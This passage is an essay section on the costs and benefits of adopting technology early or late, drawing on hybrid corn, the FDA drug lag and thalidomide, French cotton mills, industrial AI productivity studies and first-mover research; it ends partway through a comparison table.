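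Japan came closer to choosing delay. Its rulers restricted foreign trade and contact for more than 200 years, until American warships forced them to open the ports in the 1850s. Isolation had left Japan too weak at first to refuse unfavourable trade treaties, but it then imported machines and engineers, built railways from the 1870s and was among the world's richest countries a century later. Maddison's list counts Japan, the most famous latecomer to catch up, as Western, but it includes South Korea among the latecomers. South Korea's income per person was close to Ghana's in the early 1960s and is now close to Japan's. Both countries caught up by using foreign technology very intensively once they had started, which most late countries did not do.

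### Farmers who were waiting for seed

Researchers could check why some people adopted hybrid corn late. Breeders produce the seed by crossing specially selected lines of corn, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to its spread through American states and farming districts. He reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when use began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off.

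Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, points out that breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they could sell the most, and southern research stations had produced little of use before then. Farmers in each area reached one tenth close to the date when hybrids first clearly outyielded local corn there. An Alabama farmer who planted Iowa's seed in 1936 would probably have regretted it, because the South has a different growing season, insects and plant diseases.

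Farmers in the South also switched more slowly once they had suitable seed, and Griliches attributes this mainly to the smaller profit from switching. A 20% improvement adds 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 4 on land that yields 20. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, use levelled off at 30 to 60% of the corn land because hybrids were not profitable on the rest, so farmers who did not plant them there were not late adopters.

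Even in Iowa, farmers showed some deliberate caution. Almost none planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time. Most tested a small plot first, and only those who started very late began with a larger share. A test plot took one season and very little money, so these farmers got much of the benefit of waiting without waiting long.

An Iowa farmer who waited five years to plant hybrid corn lost 15 to 20% of a harvest each year, or at most one full harvest in total, before subtracting the extra cost of the seed. He could not recover that corn, but in the sixth year he could buy the same seed as his neighbours and get the same yields. Griliches was more worried about regions. Inventions tend to reach the best farming areas first and to be worth more there, so he thought such lags could by themselves cause lasting differences in regional income.

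### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Drug regulation is a clear example of deliberate delay, because officials can choose to keep a medicine off the market when they could allow it. In September 1960 a company applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blocked the application because she thought the company had tested the drug inadequately. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to babies with missing or shortened limbs. The usual estimate is that it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

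Some Americans took thalidomide despite the refusal to approve it. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, supposedly for research. About 20,000 patients received the drug, and ten women who got it from these doctors in early pregnancy had deformed babies. At that rate, about 1,000 women would have had deformed babies if two million Americans had taken the drug. This is a rough estimate, since pregnant women might have received a larger or smaller share of ordinary prescriptions. Americans lost very little from the refusal, because they could use other sedatives.

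Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed unborn babies, but her demand for better evidence kept the drug off the US market long enough for the harm to show up elsewhere. Even Wardell and Lasagna, two of the FDA's leading critics, accept in *Regulation and Drug Development* that delay "acts as insurance against hazards subsequently discovered in other countries". This protection depends on other countries going first, and in this case European families suffered the harm.

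The thalidomide scandal led Congress to tighten drug law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over trials on people and no longer had a deadline for its decisions. Wardell and Lasagna argue that the new rules would not have prevented a similar disaster, but the rules did slow the arrival of other drugs.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, which had similar medical standards but approved drugs more readily. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics called this the "drug lag". In a later article, *Rx*, he listed the United States as the 32nd country to approve the cancer drug adriamycin and the 51st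 to approve rifampin, an important treatment for tuberculosis. The country approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973.

Nitrazepam, a sleeping pill already on sale in Britain, was much less dangerous in an overdose than older sleeping pills. According to the economics website Econlib, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives because they could not get nitrazepam. It was still unavailable in the United States when he wrote about the lag again in 1979. British patients had more side effects from new drugs, but he thought the extra harm was small compared with the gains.

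At first the FDA denied that there was a problem. In 1973 one of its officials told senators that Americans were not missing any significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was close to a tautology, since the FDA would count a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough for approval. The head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew the claim the following year. The lag was partly due to one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. That official could block heart drugs, and the FDA approved none between 1968 and 1972.

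The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, blamed Congress for some of the agency's caution. He said he could not find one hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug, while there had been too many hearings about drugs it had approved to count. Officials who expect blame only for approving bad drugs will probably take too long to approve good ones.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the monetary cost of the 1962 drug law. The number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. A statistical model based on the years before the law, using sales of drugs and of doctors' services, predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so Peltzman blamed the law for the whole drop.

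The drop mattered only if the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would soon stop prescribing drugs that did not work, but the drugs launched before 1962 still had their share of the market four years later. He concluded that there had been little waste to prevent, and that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines. In Seidman's summary, the law saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs and cost $350 to $450 million through fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition.

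The weak point in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors can tell which drugs work. Many patients recover without treatment, so without a controlled trial a doctor may wrongly credit the drug. Gaylord Nelson, the senator who led the hearings, raised a version of this objection by citing a drug that doctors prescribed often and experts thought they should hardly use. Peltzman checked his results against evaluations by the American Medical Association. By his generous definition, 16 of the 80 drugs it had assessed from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He found that the money wasted on them was too small to change his conclusion. But a patient who takes a useless drug may also miss a useful one, and the price of the pills does not include that loss.

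Peltzman's main loss also comes from drugs that companies never developed, whereas a country that adopts late can still copy what others already use. The loss arises because the United States is such a large market that its rules affect what companies think is worth inventing. A small country that approved drugs two years late would hardly change what companies invent.

The United States partly caught up. *The drug lag*, a comparison covering 1977 to 1987, found 70 new drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a far smaller difference than in the 1960s. But drugs still reached the United States an average of 1.9 years later than Britain, with no improvement over the decade, and heart drugs arrived 3.2 years later. By 1985, the late arrival of rifampin no longer harmed people newly ill with tuberculosis, but some patients who had needed it years earlier had died.

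### Heart attacks

Heart attacks kill so many people that a modest improvement in treatment saves thousands of lives a year. One of the drugs missing from the American market was practolol, a beta-blocker, which slows the heart and reduces its workload. Wardell estimated in 1979 that it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors gave it to heart attack patients in the best way. The FDA cited practolol to defend its caution, because the drug had damaged the eyes of some British patients and its maker had stopped selling the tablets in 1975. Both arguments have merit, since a patient who has just had a heart attack might reasonably accept a small risk to the eyes, while a patient with mild high blood pressure should not. In 1981 the FDA approved another beta-blocker, timolol, for use after heart attacks, which gave Americans the benefit without the eye damage. Wardell's estimate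 assumes ideal use, but even a tenth of it would mean 1,000 deaths for each year of delay.

Delay can also hold up the research needed to end it. According to Wardell, an FDA official in 1969 blocked a company's trial of whether ordinary aspirin prevents further heart attacks, and asked for more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin. Five years later, the government started its own $16 million trial, which reported in 1980 and found no reduction in deaths. Convincing evidence came only in 1988, when ISIS-2, an international trial with 17,187 patients, showed that aspirin saves lives when patients start it within a day of a heart attack.

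ISIS-2 also tested streptokinase, which dissolves the clot that blocks the artery. Of the patients who received it, 9.2% died of heart or circulatory causes within five weeks, compared with 12.0% of those who got a placebo, a difference of 28 deaths per 1,000 patients. Doctors had been running trials of streptokinase since 1959, but many were too small to be conclusive.

In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues combined the streptokinase trials one by one, in the order they appeared. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results already showed that streptokinase reduced deaths. The next 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, barely changed the estimate. Most textbooks and review articles did not recommend the treatment until the second half of the 1980s. In a country with 100,000 suitable patients a year, preventing 28 deaths per 1,000 patients would have saved 42,000 lives over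 the 15 years from 1973 to 1988. The real number was probably lower, because the treatment works best in the first hours and many patients reached hospital too late.

Doctors had reasons to hesitate in 1973. Streptokinase can cause bleeding in the brain, the individual trials seemed to contradict each other, and many specialists believed that the clot was a result of the heart attack. But the usual reason to wait is to gain information, and the information already existed, though nobody combined it until the 1980s. Doctors kept waiting after it had stopped adding much to what they knew. Hospitals could catch up within a few years, since they only had to stock the drug and train staff, but that was too late for the patients they had already treated without it.

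### When delay costs most

Patients who couldn't get thalidomide could take something else to help them sleep, but most heart attack patients in the 1970s had no good alternative to streptokinase, which improved their chance of survival. An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the FDA approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy during treatment. The drug was as dangerous as before, but rejecting it would now have led to deaths.

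A delay also does more harm when people cannot make up the loss later. The Iowa farmer who tried hybrid corn late lost income that he could recover in a good year. A country that industrialises late loses far more income, and many of its people die young as a result, though their grandchildren may live as well as anyone. Late adoption of a heart attack treatment causes deaths that nothing can make up for later.

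Good evidence matters most because the people deciding do not know whether a new drug will harm patients, as thalidomide did, or save lives, as streptokinase did. Thalidomide's makers promoted it as a sleeping pill that was unusually safe in an overdose. Wardell argued for nitrazepam on the same grounds, and his argument was sound. An official who approved sleeping pills quickly for that reason would have approved both. Testing can distinguish harmful drugs from useful ones, and it need not be slow. After a quarter of a century of smaller trials, *ISIS-2* enrolled more than 17,000 patients in less than three years.

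The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 met all the conditions that make delay harmful. People were dying every day, there was no comparable substitute, and a large trial could show within months whether a vaccine worked. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The companies still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before the FDA authorised them. They saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before they knew the results, though they might have had to throw those doses away.

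## Why early users often do worse before they do better

When factories, hospitals and offices adopt a major technology, they usually have to rearrange their buildings, teach their staff new skills and give up routines that worked, and their output may fall while they do it. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance drops after adoption and later rises above its starting level. An Iowa farmer who planted hybrid corn, by contrast, got a bigger harvest the same autumn, because the new seed went into the same field and needed the same plough.

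Electricity is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but as History News Network retells David's argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built multi-story factories around it. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings.

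*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) dates the change from shaft-driven machines to machines with their own electric motors to between 1880 and 1930. An owner who electrified in 1890 installed a good technology in a building that didn't suit it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) finds that productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War.

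### How the dip arises, and who can avoid it

A firm that adopts a new technology pays for the equipment and loses some production while installing it. Its staff then spend paid hours on training and rearranging the work, which adds nothing to that year's sales. Part of the early dip in performance may therefore come from accounting, since the firm is building up know-how that its books don't count as an asset.

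The new process also runs badly at first because its parts depend on each other. Suppose you could calculate a factory's output, as a share of its potential, by scoring its layout, power supply, pay system and maintenance and multiplying the four scores together. If each scores 90%, the factory reaches 66% of its potential. If the layout scores only 30% and the other three stay at 90%, it reaches 22%.

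A late adopter benefits from early users' trouble only if it can shorten its own initial drop in output. For example, a new technology might eventually raise a factory's output from 100 units a year to 110, but a factory that has to work everything out for itself would make only 90 in each of its first two years.

| Factory | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
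| Adopts at once | 90 | 90 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 510 |
| Waits two years and learns nothing from others | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 110 | 490 |
| Waits two years and copies most of the solutions | 100 | 100 | 95 | 110 | 110 | 515 |

All three factories make 110 a year from then on, so the gaps in their totals are permanent. A factory that waits without learning anything goes through the same dip later and loses two years of gains, but one that can copy earlier users comes out ahead of the pioneer. French cotton mills are unusually good evidence of how much latecomers can copy.

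### The first French cotton mills

Until the 1760s, women spun cotton at home on simple wheels, one thread at a time. British inventors then built machines that spun many threads at once, and the earliest, the spinning jenny, roughly tripled a worker's output. The machines usually needed water power and close supervision, so spinning moved into factories. French owners could buy the machines from several domestic makers, but nobody had yet worked out how to organise a cotton mill (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020, *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*).

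A cotton mill had to be wide enough for one worker to alternate between two large machines, and strong enough to withstand their vibration. It also needed a lot of daylight, and cotton dust caught fire easily. Owners also had to decide how to pay people. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill the speed depended on the whole line of machines. Some owners paid teams, while others hired entire families and paid each family by the piece. British mills took about two generations to settle on a solution.

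Juhász and colleagues used a government survey of 340 cotton mills in 1806 and a census from around 1840 that included 528 mills. They compared these with metal works and paper mills, which also adopted new British technology in this period. Those industries had worked in factories for centuries and could fit the new equipment into their existing plants.

Between the two surveys, output per worker grew by 82% in cotton mills, 68% in metal works and 33% in paper mills. These are logarithmic growth rates, so output per worker in cotton mills was about 2.3 times as high in 1840 as in 1806. All the cotton mills already had machines in 1806, so none of this growth came from replacing hand spinning.

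Nearly all the improvement in cotton came from bad mills closing and more efficient newcomers replacing them. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th, and by 1840 only 3.2 times as much. In paper and metalworking, good and bad plants both improved. Only 5% of the cotton mills of 1806 were still in business in 1840, compared with 12% of the paper mills and 38% of the metal works.

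In 1806, when the typical mill was three years old, the younger half of mills were 58% more productive than the older half. This gap hardly changed when Juhász and colleagues adjusted for mill size, machine type and spindles per worker. If the hard part had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have been ahead. By 1840 the best way to build a mill was common knowledge, and younger mills no longer had an advantage.

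Building dimensions are recorded for 59 mills. Those built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from square to ten times as long as they were wide, as if their owners had chosen almost at random. Later owners settled on about three floors and a length twice the width. Mills close to this design were also the most likely to survive until 1840. Owners who had guessed wrong could hardly rebuild, because the money they had spent on the mill was a sunk cost.

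The surveys don't show why any particular mill closed. Juhász and colleagues found that neither the Napoleonic wars, access to markets nor the closure of small workshops could account for the pattern. They also have no figures for hand spinning, so they can't show that output ever fell below its old level, as a full J-curve would require. They do show that the pioneers performed much worse than people who started only a few years later, and that most of the pioneers eventually lost their mills.

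### Regions that gained from an early start

An earlier study of the same industry seems to show the opposite. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied what happened after Napoleon closed the Continent to British goods in 1806. Smugglers still got British yarn into France, but by longer and more expensive routes. Costs rose sharply in the north, which had traded across the Channel, and much less in the south. This protected northern spinners from British competition for reasons unrelated to their skill.

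Spinning capacity in the French Empire grew from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. The largest centres had been near Lyon, in the south, but by 1812 they were on the Channel coast. The effect lasted long after the blockade. For each spindle that protection had added to an administrative district by 1812, the district had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. An increase of one standard deviation in a district's spinning capacity in 1812 also raised output per worker in its mills in 1840 by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations.

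The abstract of the journal version, Juhász (2018), no longer mentions the productivity of individual mills, so that result deserves less weight. It reports that the protected regions had more industrial output per person up to the second half of the century, but not later.

Both studies can be right, because a region can benefit from starting early even if most of its pioneers fail. If 5% of the 340 mills of 1806 survived, only about 17 of the 528 mills in 1840 dated from 1806 or earlier, so most of the owners who profited from the north's head start must have arrived later. They could hire workers and engineers whom the pioneers had trained, and see which mills had failed. In Toulouse, for example, a mill owner brought in English engineers despite Britain's ban on their emigration. After they finished his mill, other local businessmen hired some of them, and a few of the engineers set up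 their own mills nearby.

In 1806, a mill was less productive the further it was from one of the country's best mills, even compared with others in the same district. By 1840 this relationship was less than a fifth as strong. In an interview for AEA's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász compares the spinners' know-how to riding a bicycle, which people can learn only by doing it.

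A mill owner did best by starting a few years after the pioneers and locating near them. Each owner therefore had a reason to let somebody else go first, so French officials sometimes paid firms to be the first. In Amiens they financed English machinery for one firm on condition that it shared its techniques, and other owners came to study its methods.

An early start was not enough to keep a region ahead. The area around Lyon led in 1803, but southern spinning, which stayed exposed to British yarn, shrank over the following decades. After the blockade, France kept tariffs and other barriers against British cotton, which also helped the northern mills. Juhász warns against applying the result directly to the present, when multinational companies can move technology and experts between countries much more easily. Latecomers can probably catch up faster now than a French district could in 1815.

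### AI in American factories

The most detailed evidence of a dip in performance after adopting artificial intelligence comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012, when they assume almost none used AI, and 2017, then followed the surviving firms to 2021.

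All these systems came before today's general-purpose models. They did tasks such as spotting defects in product photographs, predicting machine breakdowns and forecasting sales. Even by this broad definition, only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

McElheran and colleagues scored each plant or firm on how much AI it used. They then estimated how much productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment, changes when the score rises by one standard deviation:

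| Comparison | Loss of productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants with more and less AI in 2021 | 1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% |
| Plants for which having AI skills decided whether they used AI | 44% |

The 44% estimate calls for caution because it extrapolates from a small difference in AI use. It comes from an attempt to rule out hidden differences between plants that affect both their AI use and their productivity. The survey asked managers what had held them back from using AI. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI skills scored 0.08 standard deviations higher on AI use and had about 6% lower output per worker. The method attributes the whole 6% to the difference in AI use, so it multiplies the gap by about 12 to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. This gives a loss of 54% in output per worker, or 44% after allowing for equipment.

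Any other cause of the 6% gap would also be multiplied by 12. For instance, a manager who has never thought about AI won't report a lack of AI skills, and may run a less productive plant for other reasons. McElheran and colleagues account for management practices and workers' education. They also looked at two kinds of plant where AI skills didn't affect AI use and found no significant productivity gap there, which supports their method. But even if the method is sound, the estimate describes only about 3% of plants. An earlier draft put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. A loss of 1 to 2% is a safer estimate for the typical factory.

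The plants with more AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests they were reorganising production. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity. Many dropped practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of such practices explains about half the drop in productivity at old plants. They cite a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards for managers to deal with. If a new system replaces a routine like that before it can do the job as well, the plant loses knowledge it had spent decades collecting.

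The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that AI raised productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it in older ones, with a gain of about 3% for a five-year-old firm and a loss of about 2% for a 25-year-old firm. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less than others, possibly because they could spread the cost of the change over growing sales.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. A firm one standard deviation higher on the AI score increased its workforce by 0.8 percentage points more than other firms, its sales by 0.5 points more and its sales per worker by 0.3 points more. That gain in sales per worker is too small to make up for an initial loss of about 2%, so the figures show the start of a recovery. McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell from their data when adopters come out ahead.

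These growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021. Suppose ten firms of equal size adopt AI, and nine grow by 2% while one goes bankrupt. The survivors grow by 2%, but the ten firms together shrink by 8.2%. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of later growth are probably too favourable. They don't report how many adopters failed, so a firm can't use this study to estimate its chance of reaching the upswing if it adopts early. A study of French cotton that followed only the surviving mills would have missed about 95% of the pioneers.

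### Before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini (2026) cover more recent years in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*. They used an AI model to search transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss their results with financial analysts. They counted a company as an adopter once its calls described it using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that had been similar in size, growth and profitability.

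Before ChatGPT appeared in the last quarter of 2022, adopters' revenue grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the matched companies, and their revenue per employee grew about 1.4 points more slowly. Their employment grew at about the same rate. From that quarter on, their revenue growth no longer lagged, and their revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, though the evidence for this gain is weak. Their employment grew 0.7 points more slowly. Rice and Guerrini think the early years were the dip of a J-curve, and that companies have now begun to replace some labour with AI.

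The comparison splits the results by date, so the later period mixes companies that adopted after ChatGPT with others that had adopted up to three years earlier. The improvement could come from better AI or from the earlier adopters' experience. Companies that waited until 2023 probably avoided the dip if better AI explains the improvement, but they still had to go through it if experience does. Managers may also talk about AI without using it much, or use it without mentioning it.

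Gains may now also be visible in whole economies. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas writes that the latest American figures, after a large upward revision, show signs of a boost from AI. A modern language model needs less preparation than a system trained on a factory's own photographs of defects, so the dip may be shorter than it was in 2017. But an office that uses a model to draft contracts still has to decide who checks them and how junior staff will learn the work.

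### What a latecomer can copy

A French businessman in 1820 could see how many floors the surviving mills had, but much other knowledge was hard to get. British authors began writing manuals on the best methods only in the 1830s, and British practice didn't always suit France. British mills increasingly ran on steam and stood in crowded towns, while French mills mostly used water power and could stay in the countryside. There was room to spread out there, so French owners reduced the danger of fire by building mills with fewer floors.

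A firm that waits to adopt AI can similarly learn from others which tasks the models do well, what they cost and which suppliers are reliable. It can also hire people who have already introduced AI elsewhere. But it can't learn from others which of its own routines the new system will disrupt. This matters most for old firms, since the American losses seem to have come largely from disrupting such routines. Old firms would still face that problem after waiting.

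Firms that wait to adopt AI can use the time to make the initial drop in performance smaller. McElheran told MIT Sloan that firms which had already gone digital have "a much easier ride", because their past data help to predict future outcomes. A factory can put its maintenance records in order, and write down how its best shifts deal with breakdowns, long before it buys any AI. This work is less likely to go out of date quickly than the choice of a particular model.

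Large firms can also try a new system in one plant while their other plants wait. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI were about 40% more productive if they belonged to firms that used it elsewhere. The size of this estimate is doubtful because it relies on the same answers about AI skills as the 44% loss, but it is plausible that plants learn from each other. The firm still bears the losses from the first plant's mistakes, but it also keeps the benefit of the lessons, which in the French cotton industry usually went to others.

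## First and second movers among competing firms

Most of the French cotton pioneers lost their mills, and owners who started a few years later did better. Business researchers have asked whether the same is true of companies that launch new products. They call the firm that pioneers a market the first mover, and a firm that watches it before entering a second mover, or follower. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, business schools and consultants told companies to be first in the 1970s and early 1980s.

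### What helps the pioneer and what helps the follower

Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, argue that a pioneer's lead lasts only if something protects it. The pioneer may be able to make the product better or more cheaply than anyone else because it has a patent, secret methods or more experience. It may have taken scarce assets, such as a raw material, a good location or a place in customers' minds. Its customers may face switching costs, for instance because they have trained their staff on its product. Or it may benefit from a network effect because its product already has the most users.

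Followers have advantages too. The pioneer pays to find out what works and to explain the product to buyers, and followers benefit without paying. Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of what it cost the pioneer, and they copied 60% of such innovations within four years. A follower can also wait until customers settle on one design, as later French mill owners did with the three-floor mill.

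Changes in technology and taste can also make the pioneer's product obsolete. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines, but it lost its place in the market when banks wanted computer systems that could transfer money electronically. Pioneers are often slow to react because they own factories built for the old product, or because a better version would take sales from the one they already sell.

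Network effects can help either the first or the second mover. CBS's colour television system failed largely because its sets could not receive existing black-and-white programmes. Colour television became popular only when RCA introduced a compatible system.

Followers also arrive sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major new products that found the first competitor took nearly 33 years to appear around 1900 and only 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986.

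### How the evidence changed

Much of the early evidence came from a database called PIMS, in which managers described their own businesses. Golder and Tellis (1993) calculate in *Pioneer Advantage* that pioneers in these studies had an average market share of 29%. One of the studies covered 371 consumer-goods businesses and found shares of 29% for pioneers, 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants.

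The database had two serious flaws. It included only businesses that still existed, which created survivor bias. It also let managers decide whether their firm was "one of the pioneers", and 52% of firms were labeled that way, including several competitors in the same market.

Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories using 450 articles and 125 books by journalists and historians, written where possible when each market was new. A 1960s magazine, for example, described Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" that ran the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Most readers today would guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

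In 14 of the categories, such as soap and beer, the product was too old for anyone to identify the first seller, so the main results come from the other 36. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure if its original brand was no longer on sale in that category. They also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers in the PIMS surveys | Pioneers in the historical records | Early leaders in the historical records |
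|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Lead their market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |

Including failed pioneers explains about half of the difference between the 29% average market share in the surveys and the 10% that Golder and Tellis found, since surviving pioneers averaged 19%. Golder and Tellis suspect that much of the rest arose because successful firms wrongly identified themselves as pioneers. The early leaders' average share was almost the same as the share the surveys reported for pioneers, so these firms may have come to think of themselves as the first. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or 5 years in markets that began after the Second World War.

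A well-known comparison found that 19 of the 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led in 1983. People often cited this as proof that being first is an advantage, but some of those brands had not been first. Kellogg entered the cereal market 43 years after the first brand, and Gillette entered the safety razor market 27 years after the first.

Pioneers did worst where technology changed quickly. They failed in 12 of the 18 durable-goods categories, such as video recorders, but in only 5 of the 18 non-durable categories, such as soft drinks. In the post-war categories, the typical pioneer led its market for five years, often before the product had sold in large numbers.

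Golder and Tellis suggest that firms consider letting others go first and entering later with more resources. Their figures support this advice less than they seem to, because early leaders are successful by definition, so their results don't show how a typical firm entering 13 years late would do. With about ten brands in each category, the average brand had roughly a 10% chance of leading, and pioneers led in 11% of cases, so pioneers seem to have done about as well as the average entrant. They may have done better, because the count of ten probably omits many failed followers that old magazines didn't mention.

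### Who counts as a pioneer, and what counts as success

Golder and Tellis list 3M as the pioneer of copying machines because it launched its Thermofax in 1950, and they list Xerox, which arrived in 1959, as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the first to sell a plain-paper copier, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis reply that if researchers may define markets that narrowly, they can call almost any leader the pioneer of something, and nobody could disprove the theory of first-mover advantage.

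Reclassifying a few firms would still leave the share of categories led by pioneers far below the surveys' "almost half". If Xerox counted as a pioneer, pioneers would lead in 5 of the 36 categories, or 14%. Golder and Tellis count RCA as the pioneer of colour television. If the failed CBS system counted instead, and Xerox did not, pioneers would lead in 3 categories, or 8%.

The definition of failure matters more. Start-up founders often hope to sell their company to a larger one. If the buyer then drops the brand, Golder and Tellis record a failure, even if the founders became rich.

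Other studies of survival disagree. Robinson and Min (2002) studied industrial goods, which are products sold to businesses, and found that pioneers survived more often than early followers. Their comparison is fairer to pioneers in one respect, because it includes early followers in general, not only those that became leaders. Another review cited by Lieberman and Montgomery found no relation between order of entry and long-term survival.

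Studies usually find that pioneers have larger market shares, even where copying is easy. The first provider of a type of money market fund had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. But a larger share does not necessarily mean a larger profit. In 1997 VanderWerf and Mahon showed that studies were much more likely to find an advantage for pioneers if they measured success by market share. When they excluded those studies, and studies that used some other methods they considered doubtful, they found no evidence of an advantage.

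Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Pioneering could still be worthwhile, although UCLA Anderson Review presents this finding as a long-term disadvantage. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the first 13 years account for about 71% of the present value of a constant stream of profits. If the later disadvantage were as large each year as the early advantage, the pioneer would still be well ahead in present value.

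The effect of going first is also hard to separate from the effect of being a good firm. Samsung was first with several generations of memory chips and used the high early profits from each generation to develop the next. Its success may be due to its skills as much as its timing, and a weaker firm that copied the timing might have failed.

Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though being first helps in some circumstances. He thinks giant companies should usually wait for somebody else to create the market and then follow quickly, while a small start-up has little choice but to go first, at least in a niche. This fits Jensen's model, in which the strongest firm can let a weaker one test demand.

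### Followers that improve the product

In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi studied 13 brands in two categories of prescription drugs. In both categories, only some of the late entrants offered a real improvement.

A study of competing drug brands split each brand's sales into first-time and repeat purchases, then estimated how those sales depended on the brand's own marketing, how many people already used it, and how far its competitors had spread. Late entrants with an improved drug grew faster than the pioneer, had more potential customers and won more repeat purchases. As they spread, they also slowed the pioneer's growth and made its marketing less effective, while the pioneer's sales had no such effect on them. Late entrants without an improvement had fewer potential customers than the pioneer, fewer repeat purchases and less effective marketing.

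Zantac is a well-known example of a drug that entered the market late and succeeded. Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013) describes how Glaxo launched it in the early 1980s against an established ulcer medicine. Zantac had fewer side effects, and within a few years it was the world's best-selling prescription drug. Glaxo didn't have to teach doctors that a pill could treat ulcers, because the maker of the earlier drug had already done that.

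Shankar and colleagues explain how a follower can win, but they can't show how often followers do, because an improved late entrant overtook the pioneer in both of the categories they chose. Thirteen brands are also too few to support strong conclusions about other industries, and drugs are unusual because trials can prove that one is better than another. Kellogg Insight suggests that late entrants do best where buyers can judge quality objectively, as with cars, and that pioneers do better where quality is a matter of taste or prestige, as with champagne.

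### Why a buyer is in a different position from a seller

These studies are about which seller ends up with the customers, but most schools and hospitals that buy a technology aren't trying to win a market. The same mechanism can therefore affect early sellers and early buyers in opposite ways.

| Mechanism | Effect on an early seller | Effect on an early buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce assets | Gets the best locations and suppliers | Usually gains little, since the maker can produce more, though skilled staff may be scarce |
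| Switching costs | Keeps its customers | Is stuck with a product that may turn out to be inferior |
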